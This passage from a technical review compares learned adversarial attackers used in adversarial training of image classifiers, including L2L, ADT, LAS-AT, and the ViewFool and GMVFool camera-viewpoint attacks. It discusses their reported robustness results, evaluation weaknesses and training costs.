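| Image only | 294 | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Image and gradient | 618 | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 49.68% |
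| Two-step | 805 | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 52.71% |
| PGD | 1,311 | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – |

The two-step attacker used only two gradients per image and came within 0.6 points of PGD-100, while the one-gradient attacker came within 2 points. Both were stronger than PGD-20, but the test favoured them because each attacked the network it had trained alongside. PGD-20 also started slowly, because it began almost exactly at the original image and moved each pixel by about a tenth of the limit per step.

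The amortization gap is a difference in loss, so differences in accuracy reflect it only roughly. If an attacker reaches a loss of 3 on an image and a longer search reaches 6, the gap is 3. But if the network already misclassifies the image at a loss of 3, the longer search does not change accuracy.

Training against the image-only attacker had almost no effect on the target network, whose accuracy of 94.53% on unaltered images is about what ordinary training achieves. This attacker received neither information about the target network's current weaknesses nor the correct label. The other two attackers received the label indirectly, through its effect on the gradient.

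The apparent advantage over PGD training is less certain. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues took their PGD baseline of 47.04% from Mądry and colleagues rather than training their own. Training settings alone can produce a difference this large. Dong and colleagues measured 45.88% accuracy under PGD-20 for the network that Mądry's group had released, and 50.03% for PGD training with their own settings. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues did train a baseline, and the advantage remained. Under PGD-100, the PGD-trained network reached 22.06%, compared with 26.69% after training against the one-gradient attacker and 29.75% after training against the two-step attacker.

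No code was available, so Dong and colleagues also tried to reproduce the CIFAR-10 results from the settings in the paper, but failed. They then trained L2L with their own settings. The resulting network was slightly less robust than one trained with PGD's per-example search under the same settings. It reached 48.55% accuracy under PGD-20 and 47.14% under PGD-100, compared with 50.03% and 49.40% for the PGD-trained network.

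A single test can mislead, as results in Jiang and colleagues' appendix show. They built a slimmer attacker that shrinks the image internally, which cut the time per epoch from 620 to 480 seconds. The network trained against its one-gradient version kept 53.02% accuracy under PGD-20, more than the network trained against the full-sized attacker. Under C&W, it kept only 42.72%, compared with 53.5% for the network trained against the full-sized attacker.

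Their highest figures should be read with similar caution. They came from combining the one-gradient attacker with adversarial interpolation training, which pulls an image's internal features towards those of another image and softens its label. The combination reached 80.87% accuracy under PGD-20 and 73.46% under 100-step C&W, compared with 75.33% and 61.69% for interpolation training alone. Both networks lost accuracy with every stronger attack, so an even stronger one might well have lowered the figures.

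### A distribution of attacks for each image

Adversarial distributional training (ADT), the method of Dong and colleagues, looks for a whole distribution of damaging pixel changes around each image, with an entropy bonus to keep it from shrinking to a point. In the per-example version, each change has the form

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\tanh(\mu+\sigma r)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change and $r$ is random noise from a standard Gaussian. The vectors $\mu$ and $\sigma$ contain one number for each pixel value and set the centre and width of the distribution. For every image, the training program improves $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by seven gradient steps, averaging five random draws at each step. It can backpropagate through the draws, because the randomness enters only through $r$, so it does not need REINFORCE. Later work fits similar distributions to camera viewpoints, which have far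 fewer parameters.

The amortized version replaces these steps with a generator network that outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$ directly. A third version, the implicit generator, takes 64 random numbers as extra input and outputs a pixel change. Its distribution can have any shape, including several peaks, but there is no formula for its entropy. Dong and colleagues therefore train another network to recover the random numbers from the pixel change. Recovery is possible only if different random numbers produce different changes, so rewarding it keeps the outputs varied.

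The main text describes both generators as working from the image, but the appendix shows that they also receive two loss gradients, one at the original image and one at the image after an FGSM attack. Dong and colleagues added these gradients because the image-only attacker of Jiang and colleagues had done so badly. Their generators are therefore semi-amortized, like the two-step attacker. The gradients may explain why these generators worked where the image-only attacker failed, but confirming this would require testing a version without them.

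To measure attack strength, Dong and colleagues froze five target networks and trained new generators against each. They also gave the per-example attack more computation than in training, with 20 steps of ten draws each. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under each attack, with their FGSM results for comparison.

| Training of the target network | FGSM | PGD-20 | Per-example distribution | Gaussian generator | Implicit generator |
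|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.24% | 9.83% |
| PGD | 58.30% | 50.03% | 49.97% | 50.46% | 50.36% |
| ADT, per-example | 60.41% | 52.18% | 51.96% | 52.71% | 52.82% |
| ADT, Gaussian generator | 62.42% | 51.95% | 51.62% | 52.85% | 52.72% |
| ADT, implicit generator | 64.89% | 52.28% | 51.46% | 52.76% | 52.48% |

On the four robust networks, the generators came within a point of PGD-20 and within 1.3 points of the per-example distribution. On the undefended network, they failed on more than 9% of the images, although both searches succeeded on all of them.

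FGSM is a useful baseline here because the generators' input already contains the gradient that FGSM uses. On the PGD-trained network, PGD-20 lowered accuracy by 8.3 points more than FGSM did, and the Gaussian generator achieved 95% of that difference. On the undefended network, it achieved only 23% of the corresponding difference. The shape of the loss is a likely reason. Dong and colleagues found that ADT produced smoother loss surfaces than ordinary training. On a smooth surface, a gradient at the image remains a good guide some distance away, so two gradients may be nearly enough, whereas each step of a search on a rough surface can provide information that the first gradients did not. The loss as a function of rotation has many low peaks, so it looks more like the rough case.

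Lag cannot explain the failures on the undefended network, because that network did not change while the generators learned. The remaining possible explanations are missing information, limited capacity and incomplete training.

### What the generators cost in robustness

Dong and colleagues then compared the trained networks. Their overall robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in a set that includes FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100, C&W and the attack on internal features. The first three columns below use this measure. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The last column shows accuracy under PGD-100 in a separate experiment with a better training recipe, which tuned the penalty on large weights and stopped training early.

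| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CIFAR-10, better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.26% | 24.49% | 73.38% | 54.20% |
| ADT, per-example | 50.56% | 27.13% | 75.55% | 55.01% |
| ADT, Gaussian generator | 50.04% | 26.87% | 75.00% | 54.58% |
| ADT, implicit generator | 49.81% | 26.80% | 74.13% | 54.43% |

On CIFAR-10, amortization lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points compared with the per-example distributions, but the generators still outperformed PGD training. The better recipe raised every method's accuracy and shrank the generators' lead over PGD to less than half a point. Changing the recipe thus helped PGD training much more than changing the attacker did.

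Dong and colleagues suspect that the generators performed worse than the per-example version because their limited capacity made it hard to find a suitable distribution for every image. The experiments do not establish this, since they did not vary the generator's size. Lag during training may also have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the generators that attacked frozen networks also fell slightly short.

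The stronger attacker also did not always produce the more robust network. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues used TRADES, a training loss that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stable predictions under attack. At one setting of that balance, overall robust accuracy was 50.78% with the Gaussian generator and 49.05% with the per-example version. With more weight on stability, the two were almost equal, at 54.09% and 54.21%.

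The variety of the attacks, as well as their strength, may matter for training. Against the undefended network, both PGD and sampling from a per-example distribution succeeded on every image, but the sampled pixel changes were 1.95 apart on average, compared with 1.56 for PGD runs from different random starts. This measurement covered 100 test images and did not include the generators, so it does not show that their outputs were equally varied.

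Dong and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by training with the Gaussian generator at different entropy bonus weights, $\lambda=0$, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A larger weight generally gave higher entropy and better robustness, but too large a weight reduced robustness, which fits the trade-off derived earlier. The rerun of L2L gives similar evidence. It used the same generator architecture to output a single perturbation per image, and its network reached 47.14% accuracy under PGD-100, about four points below the networks trained against either ADT generator.

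### Attackers that do without gradients

The failure of the image-only attacker does not settle whether a network can attack well without a gradient as input. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, tested such an attacker, a small fully connected network that receives an image and its correct label. They froze each classifier and trained a separate attacker against it, so the attacker could not fall behind a changing classifier. The images were MNIST digits with pixel values scaled between −1 and 1.

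When pixels could change by up to 0.1, FGSM made an undefended classifier misclassify 44.6% of the test images, and the attack network 69.7%. The difference was larger on a classifier that Hamm and Mehra had hardened through 80 rounds of generating FGSM examples and retraining on them. With changes of up to 0.2, that classifier's error rate was 13.1% under FGSM and 100% under the attack network.

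An attacker can thus store a lot of information about a fixed target in its weights, at least on simple images. The label probably helped, although Hamm and Mehra say it was not strictly necessary and mainly made training easier. The network was compared only with FGSM, so the result does not show that it rivals a good search. Classifiers trained on FGSM examples can be extremely weak against longer searches. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, one such classifier had 79.86% accuracy under FGSM but 0.12% under PGD-20.

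Hamm and Mehra also trained classifiers against their attack network. In the usual alternating scheme, the classifier responds to the attacker's current weights, and the attacker can then move on to something new. They added a penalty that makes the classifier anticipate this. In the notation used here, the classifier minimizes

$$L(\theta,\psi)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\psi L(\theta,\psi)\big\|^2$$

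where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term is large when a small change to the attacker's weights $\psi$ would sharply raise the loss, so the classifier learns to leave the attacker few easy improvements. With pixel changes of up to 0.4, a newly trained attack network caused 89.7% errors after ordinary alternating training and 36.4% after training with the penalty. At limits of 0.1 and 0.2 the penalty made little difference, and both classifiers had error rates below 2%.

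The high error rate after alternating training suggests that a classifier can resist the attacker it trained with and still be vulnerable to a new attacker of the same type. A fair test should therefore train a new attacker against the finished classifier, as Hamm and Mehra did. Training against the attack network also gave considerable protection from FGSM on MNIST, but gradient-based attacks remained very effective on CIFAR-10, consistent with what Jiang and colleagues found for their image-only attacker.

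*The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Universal Adversarial Augmenter, a generator that receives only the image and finishes learning before the target network starts training. The generator trains for ten epochs against a classifier that gets new random weights at the start of each epoch and keeps them until the next. This is meant to teach the generator patterns that disturb many networks instead of exploiting one. Its weights are then frozen, and it supplies pixel changes for training any number of target networks.

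On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 48.83% accuracy under PGD and 46.92% under C&W, compared with 0.43% and 1.77% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 92.29%, well above what is usual for networks this robust. At face value, a frozen attacker with no information about the target did roughly as well as PGD.

Results on the other datasets cast doubt on this. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with the augmenter reached 19.5% accuracy under one-step FGSM but 30.46% under PGD. An attack with many steps should lower accuracy at least as much as an attack with one. When it doesn't, researchers usually suspect that the gradients have become misleading (gradient masking) or that the attack is poorly configured. The ordinarily trained network showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, with 2.81% under FGSM and 5.98% under PGD, which suggests that the attack was poorly configured.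 C&W lowered the accuracy of the network trained with the augmenter to 13.88%. On SVHN, PGD was the stronger attack, with accuracy at 41.94% under PGD and 82.46% under C&W.

Soft labels, which give the correct class somewhat less than full probability and spread the rest over the other classes, are another concern. Wang and colleagues found that soft labels alone raised the "robust" accuracy of AugMix, an ordinary augmentation method, from 3.75% to 44.15%. The lower figure matches AugMix's accuracy under FGSM, so the gain was apparently measured against this one-step attack, which gradient masking can easily defeat. They recommend combining their generator with soft labels and other augmentations. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the reported robustness comes from the generator, or how much would survive a stronger attack.

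### Keeping part of the search

Other methods keep the iterative search and learn how to conduct it. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) first tested whether a better search would help. On MNIST, they replaced PGD's fixed step size with one chosen at each step by testing how much the loss rose. This stronger attack lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 87.33% to 86.09%. A network trained with the adaptive steps reached 88.00% under the same attack. Testing several step sizes at each step is too slow for routine training, so they trained a network to choose the steps.

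Xiong and Hsieh's learned optimizer is a recurrent network with only 120 weights. At each step it receives the loss gradient for one pixel value, along with a memory of earlier steps, and outputs the change to that value. The same weights serve every pixel, but each pixel has its own memory. Xiong and Hsieh left out the constant terms that such networks usually contain, because these would keep moving pixels even after the gradient had vanished at a peak. They trained the optimizer on the loss after each of its ten steps, counting the later steps more heavily.

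The table shows the accuracy of a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 under different attacks.

| Attack | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 42.32% |
| Learned optimizer | 10 | 41.07% |
| PGD | 100 | 40.75% |
| Learned optimizer | 40 | 40.70% |

In ten steps, the learned optimizer achieved about 80% of the improvement that PGD gained from 90 extra steps. It also kept improving when run for 40 steps, although it had trained on only ten. Like PGD, it is limited by raising the ordinary training loss. On a network trained with TRADES, C&W was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 45.94%, compared with 48.38% for the learned optimizer.

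Training with the stronger search gave modest gains. Accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 40.75% to 42.89% on the same architecture and from 45.13% to 45.98% on a larger network. Xiong and Hsieh evaluated these networks with several attacks, including PGD-100 and 100-step C&W, but not with AutoAttack.

They also tested L2LDA, an earlier method whose convolutional generator produces pixel changes over several steps. The generator has about 500,000 weights, roughly 4,000 times as many as the learned optimizer. L2LDA was a weaker attacker than ten-step PGD, leaving the PGD-trained network in the table with 43.55% accuracy. A network trained against L2LDA had 34.27% accuracy under PGD-100, more than six points below one trained against PGD. A larger attacker is therefore not always stronger, and replacing PGD with a learned attacker in training can make the target network less robust.

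LAS-AT, the method of Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, leaves PGD's update rule alone and learns its settings. A strategy network looks at each image and outputs probabilities for three choices: the largest permitted pixel change, the step size and the number of steps. PGD then runs with the settings drawn. Since the number of steps is a discrete choice, the strategy network learns by REINFORCE. Its reward is

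$$r=L_{\text{attack}}-2\,L_{\text{PGD}}-4\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the target network's loss on the attacked image. The other two losses are computed after the target has taken one trial training step on that image: $L_{\text{PGD}}$ under a standard PGD attack and $L_{\text{clean}}$ on the unaltered image. The strategy network therefore does not simply look for the worst case. It also earns reward for attacks that teach the target something useful. In an experiment on a smaller network, the two additional terms raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.06% to 49.89%.

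Jia and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack, which makes their results more convincing than those that rest on PGD alone. In their comparison, GAIRAT, another variant of adversarial training, had 59.54% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 40.30% under AutoAttack. Adding the strategy network to PGD training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.69% to 53.58% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.86% to 29.03% on CIFAR-100. Adding it to TRADES raised accuracy by 0.75 and 2.18 points, respectively.

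However, the comparison is not fully matched, because the strategy network could choose pixel changes of up to 15 steps on the 255-step scale, while all tests used a limit of 8. Some of the gain may come from training on larger changes rather than from getting better at finding the worst changes within the test limit. Jia and colleagues also tried random search over the same settings and ranges, and the resulting networks were less robust under every attack, which suggests that the wider range does not explain the whole gain.

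At first the strategy network used all the permitted limits, but late in training it mostly chose a few large ones. An attacker whose reward includes the loss should do this, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does and more. The narrowing is therefore not evidence of harmful mode collapse. It is also weak evidence about how varied the pixel changes were, because PGD still searched for those separately on each image.

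### Time saved and time added

Only some of these methods are faster than the search they build on. The table gives training time as a multiple of PGD training time in the same experiments. The PGD baseline took seven steps per image in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, and ten in those of Jiang and colleagues and of Xiong and Hsieh.

| Method | Time relative to PGD training |
|---|---|
| L2L, image only | 0.22 |
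| L2L, image and gradient | 0.47 |
| L2L, two-step | 0.61 |
| ADT, either generator | slightly over 0.5 |
| ADT, per-example | nearly 5 |
| LAS-AT | 1.4 |
| Learned optimizer | 2.2 |
| L2LDA | 16 |

The ADT generators offer the clearest speedup. Training with them was almost ten times as fast as training with per-example distributions, and overall robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was less than a percentage point lower. Training with the fastest attacker in the table produced a network with no robustness.

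LAS-AT and the learned optimizer add a network to the search without removing any steps, so they require more computation than PGD. The amount depends heavily on how often the extra network is trained. With the most frequent updates to its strategy network, LAS-AT took 1,378 minutes, compared with 261 for PGD training. Jia and colleagues reduced this to 365 minutes by updating the network less often, and robustness rose slightly. Less frequent updates apparently do little harm when the attacker chooses only a few settings.

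## Coverage measured on three-dimensional viewpoints

The pixel experiments measured an attack's strength but revealed little about how many different weaknesses it exposed. Camera viewpoints suit that question better, because only six numbers specify a viewpoint: three rotation angles (yaw, pitch and roll) and three shifts. Classifiers also fail on many viewpoints. A network that recognizes a chair from the front may misclassify it from above.

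*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searched for viewpoints that mislead classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Like ADT, which Dong also led, it used a distribution of damaging changes with an entropy bonus, but it applied the changes to the camera. The search could choose any yaw, a 60-degree range of pitch, a 140-degree range of roll and small shifts. These limits were meant to keep the object recognizable to people.

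A photograph does not show the far side of an object, so the search needs a three-dimensional model. Dong and colleagues trained a neural radiance field (NeRF) for each object on 100 images from different sides. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the program samples points along the line of sight and adds up their colours, giving less weight to points behind dense material.

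In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) plotted the loss of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, against yaw and pitch. They found several separate regions of high loss, so an attack that finds one can easily miss the others.

### Fitting a distribution to each object

For each object, ViewFool looks for the distribution $p$ over viewpoints that solves

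$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p}\big[L(\theta,R(\phi),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

where $\phi$ contains the six camera parameters and $R(\phi)$ is the image rendered from that viewpoint. As in ADT, the distribution is a Gaussian squeezed into the allowed range by a tanh function, with a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$ for each parameter, 12 numbers in all.

The renderer is differentiable, but backpropagating through a single image of 400 by 400 pixels would take more than 300 gigabytes of GPU memory. ViewFool therefore estimates the gradient from the losses alone, using the same mathematical identity as REINFORCE. At each step it draws $k=50$ sets of standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon_j$, renders the viewpoints given by $\mu+\sigma\epsilon_j$ and records the losses $L_j$. The loss term then changes the centre and width in proportion to

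$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_j L_j\,\sigma\epsilon_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{k}\sum_j L_j\,\frac{\sigma(\epsilon_j^2-1)}{2}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and there are two draws, $\epsilon=+1$ with a loss of 3 and $\epsilon=-1$ with a loss of 1. The first expression equals (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, so the centre moves towards the more damaging view. The width stays the same because $\epsilon^2-1$ is zero for both draws. The distribution would widen if the high losses were far from the centre and narrow if they were close to it. The gradient of the entropy term has an explicit formula in terms of the drawn noise and does not depend on the rendered images.

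Ruan and colleagues' attack, GMVFool, replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, each with its own centre, widths and weight. For each draw, GMVFool first selects a component with probability equal to its weight. It divides that component's loss update by the same weight, so rarely selected components still update at a comparable average rate.

ViewFool and GMVFool optimize a separate distribution of viewpoints for every object. Neither uses a network to predict an object's damaging viewpoints, so both are forms of per-example search, not learned attackers. They save some repeated work because each distribution, once optimized, can supply any number of damaging views of its object. They also provide a standard for coverage that a learned attacker would have to meet.

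### How much spread the entropy bonus adds

Dong and colleagues varied the weight of the entropy bonus while attacking ResNet-50 on 100 synthetic objects. The table gives the attack's success rate, which is the share of images the classifier got wrong, for views drawn from the distribution and for the view at its centre. It also gives the standard deviation of each angle.

| $\lambda$ | Success, drawn views | Success, centre | Yaw | Pitch | Roll |
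|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.01% | 96% | 4.6° | 1.7° | 2.5° |
| 0.001 | 90.63% | 98% | 15.7° | 3.4° | 6.6° |
| 0.01 | 88.79% | 98% | 21.6° | 3.4° | 7.5° |
| 0.1 | 88.85% | 98% | 22.2° | 3.6° | 8.0° |
| 1 | 77.00% | 92% | 23.9° | 4.2° | 9.2° |

Without the bonus, the distributions nearly collapsed, as expected from theory. A bonus of 0.01 made the spread in yaw almost five times as large and lowered success by about three points. Raising the bonus to 1 lowered success by another 12 points and added little spread. Even then, the yaw angles covered only a small part of the circle, with a standard deviation well below the 104 degrees of uniformly random yaw.

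Dong and colleagues attribute the higher success at the centre to better exploration, which helps the search escape low peaks of the loss. The evidence for this is slight, because the improvement from 96% to 98% amounts to two objects in a single run. Views drawn from the wider distributions also transferred better to other classifiers. For views found against ResNet-50, the distributions with $\lambda=0.01$ beat those with $\lambda=0$ on all nine other classifiers tested. For views found against a transformer, they did so on six of nine. Transfer matters for adversarial training because an attack should stay useful between updates.

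### Similar success with different coverage

Ruan and colleagues compared the single Gaussian with mixtures on several undefended classifiers. The table shows the success rate of sampled views and the entropy of each distribution for ResNet-50 and Swin-B, a transformer.

| Search | ResNet-50 success | ResNet-50 entropy | Swin-B success | Swin-B entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random views | 64.12% | – | 19.88% | – |
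| ViewFool | 91.50% | −10.14 | 73.85% | −10.71 |
| GMVFool, 1 component | 92.13% | −10.17 | 74.02% | −10.62 |
| GMVFool, 3 components | 89.20% | −3.75 | 72.48% | −4.05 |
| GMVFool, 5 components | 91.56% | −0.69 | 70.16% | −1.07 |

On ResNet-50, ViewFool and the five-component mixture had almost the same success rate, although their entropies differed widely. Success rate measures only how often the drawn views fool the classifier, so an attack that always returns views from one bad region can succeed as often as one that covers several. A single Gaussian wide enough to reach two regions would also draw many harmless views from between them.

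Entropy and attack success rate have to be read together. Uniformly random views have the highest possible entropy, but they fooled Swin-B only 20% of the time. On ResNet-50, the five-component mixture increased coverage without lowering the success rate, while on Swin-B the success rate fell by almost four points.

The entropy of a continuous distribution is negative when the probability is concentrated in a small enough volume. Its value also depends on the units, so only differences in entropy are informative. The difference of 9.45 between ViewFool and the five-component mixture corresponds to an effective volume about 12,700 times as large, or a range nearly five times as wide for each of the six parameters if the increase is spread evenly across them.

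Most of that increase, at least 7.8, must come from components that are wider than ViewFool's single Gaussian, because dividing probability among five components, even in separate regions, adds at most $\log 5$, or 1.61, to their average entropy. Ruan and colleagues also plotted the distributions, and the mixture's curves had more peaks. But entropy measures the volume of damaging views much better than the number of distinct weaknesses. Counting those would require mapping the loss over the whole range of viewpoints and checking which high-loss regions the distribution reaches.

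### Reusing solutions during training

Ruan and colleagues then used GMVFool as the inner maximization of adversarial training, which they call viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT). They built a dataset, IM3D, of 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes, and used nine objects per class for training and one for testing. They took classifiers that had already been trained in the ordinary way and trained them for another 60 epochs, with one adversarial view for every 32 ImageNet photographs.

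Rebuilding every distribution in every epoch would have been too slow, so VIAT reuses earlier solutions. In the first epoch, each object's distribution receives 50 gradient steps. In each later epoch, VIAT picks one object per class and gives its distribution ten more steps from where it stopped. For 900 training objects, this comes to about 104,000 steps instead of 2.7 million. However, each distribution is updated only once every nine epochs on average, so it lags behind the changing classifier.

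A faster renderer saved even more time. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the same work, reports that ViewFool took eight hours per object and GMVFool took three minutes. Both methods need 5,000 renderings per object at the published settings, so most of the difference probably comes from GMVFool's use of Instant-NGP, a fast variant of NeRF, rather than from the mixture.

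VIAT also shares distributions within a class, so for a view of one sofa it sometimes draws the viewpoint from another sofa's distribution. Ruan and colleagues had plotted the loss for several sofas against two of the angles, and the high-loss regions were in similar places. Sharing distributions is a crude form of amortization, in which the class label predicts where an object's bad viewpoints are. The similarity between sofas also suggests that a network could learn the pattern.

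### Loss of diversity late in training

Ruan and colleagues introduced sharing mainly because the distributions became less diverse late in training, despite the mixture and the entropy bonus, and the classifier overfitted to the few viewpoints that remained. The loss of diversity is surprising because, according to the formula for the entropy-regularized optimum, a fixed bonus should spread out the attacker's distribution as the losses shrink.

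One possible explanation is that the search did not reach that optimum. A narrow component samples only nearby views, and it moves slowly because the update to its centre is proportional to its width. If a new weakness appears on the other side of the object, the search may never reach it in ten steps from the old position. Sharing helps here because it adds viewpoints that the object's own search has missed or abandoned.

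Some loss of diversity may also be appropriate, because an object has fewer bad viewpoints as the classifier improves. Ruan and colleagues observed that when an object has few bad viewpoints, surplus components overlap or fade, so $K$ sets only an upper limit on diversity. They call this adaptive degradation. A shrinking distribution can therefore reflect either a classifier with fewer weaknesses or a search that no longer finds them. The improvement from sharing suggests that the search was at least part of the cause.

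Robust accuracy rose with the number of components up to 15 and then fell. Each step used 100 renderings, so with 15 components each one received about seven, from which the program had to estimate updates to 12 centres and widths. Adding more components makes these estimates noisier. The best sharing probability was 0.5, and higher values reduced accuracy. Too much sharing may hurt because borrowed viewpoints do less damage when objects of the same class differ in shape. However, in the extended version's formula, this number is the probability of using the object's own distribution, whereas the text describes it as the probability of sharing. The two are equivalent at 0.5 but differ above it, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

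### Robustness after training

The table shows accuracy on adversarial views of the test objects. ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

| Training | ResNet-50, ViewFool | ResNet-50, GMVFool | ViT-B/16, ViewFool | ViT-B/16, GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.28% | 8.98% | 25.70% | 29.10% |
| Common views | 16.52% | 19.30% | 43.32% | 46.48% |
| Random views | 34.80% | 33.52% | 62.03% | 67.34% |
| Against ViewFool | 55.12% | 58.75% | 79.53% | 82.03% |
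| Against GMVFool | 59.84% | 59.61% | 82.81% | 83.13% |

Training on damaging views helped much more than training on random ones. Under the GMVFool attack, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 9% to 34% after training on random views and to 59% after training on ViewFool's views. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs changed by less than half a percentage point in every case.

The mixture's additional benefit was smaller, raising ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.9 points under GMVFool and by 4.7 under ViewFool. Incomplete coverage fits the numbers better than Ruan and colleagues' conclusion that training against ViewFool overfits to that attack. An overfitted network usually does especially well against its own training attack, but the network trained against ViewFool did worse against ViewFool than against GMVFool. If coverage was incomplete, training removed the failures in the regions that ViewFool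 had found, and a new ViewFool search on the finished network found others.

The comparison lacks an important baseline, the worst-of-ten search that Engstrom and colleagues used. Random views fooled the undefended ResNet-50 64% of the time, so the worst of ten random views would probably have been a strong attack here too, at least early in training.

Ruan and colleagues used randomized smoothing to test robustness without a search. This method averages a classifier's predictions over many slightly different viewpoints. If one class leads by a wide enough margin, the averaged prediction provably stays the same within a certain distance of the starting viewpoint. Certified accuracy for ResNet-50 rose from 41% to 77% after VIAT. The guarantee is probabilistic because it relies on sampled views, and it covers only the neighbourhood of one typical viewpoint, so the classifier could still fail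 in regions further away.

Gains on images of real objects were much smaller. On Objectron, a collection of everyday videos, the accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 76.3% to 76.7% for shoes and from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras, with gains for the other three categories in between. On ObjectNet, which includes photographs from unusual angles, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%, compared with 36.0% after training on random views. The gain was larger on MIRO, a multi-view dataset, where accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.9%. Photographs taken without an attack contain fewer worst-case viewpoints, so VIAT has less to correct. The difference between synthetic training objects and real ones may also have limited the benefit.

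### Later methods

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for many photographs of each object. Its attack cuts the object out of a single image, reconstructs it in three dimensions with a pretrained model, moves it, and uses a diffusion model to put it back into the scene. The objective includes a naturalness score because the search otherwise tended to find distorted images instead of real weaknesses in recognition. On the resulting images, the recognition performance of the vision-language models OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 fell by 65% to 80%. AdvDreamer still searches separately for every image, and it fits a single Gaussian, so like ViewFool it has difficulty with separate bad regions.

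An older method, *SADA* (2018), comes closer to predicting bad viewpoints directly. It trains a generative adversarial network, which turns random numbers into new samples, to model the distribution of damaging conditions in a simulated environment, including camera viewpoints. Once trained, the network can produce new candidates without another search. To replace ViewFool in training, it would also have to adapt its output to each new object and to the classifier as it changes.

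In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) select views from 4.6 million existing or pre-rendered images showing objects from many sides, instead of searching for new viewpoints. They estimate that VIAT needs around 400 GPU hours for ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects, which makes it impractical for large vision-language models such as CLIP. These models represent images and text as points in a shared space, where matching pairs lie close together. Before each epoch, Omniview-Tuning computes a central point for each object and selects the five views furthest from it. Training then moves those views towards the centre while keeping images matched to their captions.

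For OpenCLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, this raised average accuracy on four viewpoint benchmarks from 42.8% to 52.4%. The largest gain, 22.4 points, came on ImageNet-V+, which consists of GMVFool's views of IM3D objects. Omniview-Tuning's training data also include images from IM3D, so the model may have been trained on some of those objects. On a benchmark of real photographs with unusual poses, the gain was 5.9 points.

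Ruan and colleagues also tested whether choosing the most extreme views mattered. Omniview-Tuning averaged 52.6% on the viewpoint benchmarks, and a version that picked views at random averaged 51.5%. Random views thus provided about nine-tenths of the improvement over the original model, compared with only about half in the VIAT experiments with ResNet-50. Differences between the tests could explain this gap, because VIAT's test searches for new failures in each finished classifier, while Omniview-Tuning's benchmarks contain fixed images, many of which are not worst cases for the model under test.

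## Benchmark results of Adversarial AutoAugment

ViewFool and GMVFool run a separate search for every object, whereas Adversarial AutoAugment trains a policy network that can choose any image operation, even a non-differentiable one. Its published results are error rates on standard image classification test sets. They show how much the attacker helps training, but they do not measure its strength or coverage, because the test images are untransformed.

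Adversarial AutoAugment reverses the reward used in *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018), which trained a recurrent network to write augmentation policies. A policy consists of five sub-policies, each of which applies two operations in a row, such as a shear followed by colour inversion. Each operation has a magnitude and a probability of being used. During training, every image receives one of the sub-policies at random.

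Cubuk and colleagues scored each policy by training a small classifier with it from scratch and measuring the accuracy on held-out images. This validation accuracy was the recurrent network's reward. They scored about 15,000 policies per dataset and combined the five best. Even with small classifiers and reduced datasets, the search took 5,000 GPU hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor) for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

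Zhang and colleagues reward their policy network for raising the target network's training loss. Training the target network already involves computing this loss, so no extra classifiers are needed. The policies can also change as the target network improves. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) had replaced AutoAugment's fixed policy with a schedule that changes during training, but it learned the schedule on a smaller task first.

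The new reward also removes a safeguard. AutoAugment would give a low reward to a policy that turned every image black, because a classifier trained with that policy would learn nothing. Adversarial AutoAugment would give the same policy a high reward.

### The training loop

Zhang and colleagues kept AutoAugment's 16 operations and ten magnitudes but dropped the probabilities, because an operation's effect on the loss takes longer to appear when the operation is applied only some of the time. A policy consists of ten operations, each with a type and a magnitude, so the recurrent network makes 20 discrete choices in sequence. There are about $1.1\times10^{22}$ possible policies.

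Each epoch has five steps:

1. The policy network draws eight policies.
2. The training program makes eight copies of each batch and applies a different policy to each copy.
3. The target network updates its weights using the average gradient over all eight copies.
4. The program averages the loss under each policy over the whole epoch.
5. It normalizes the eight averages and uses them for a single REINFORCE update of the policy network.

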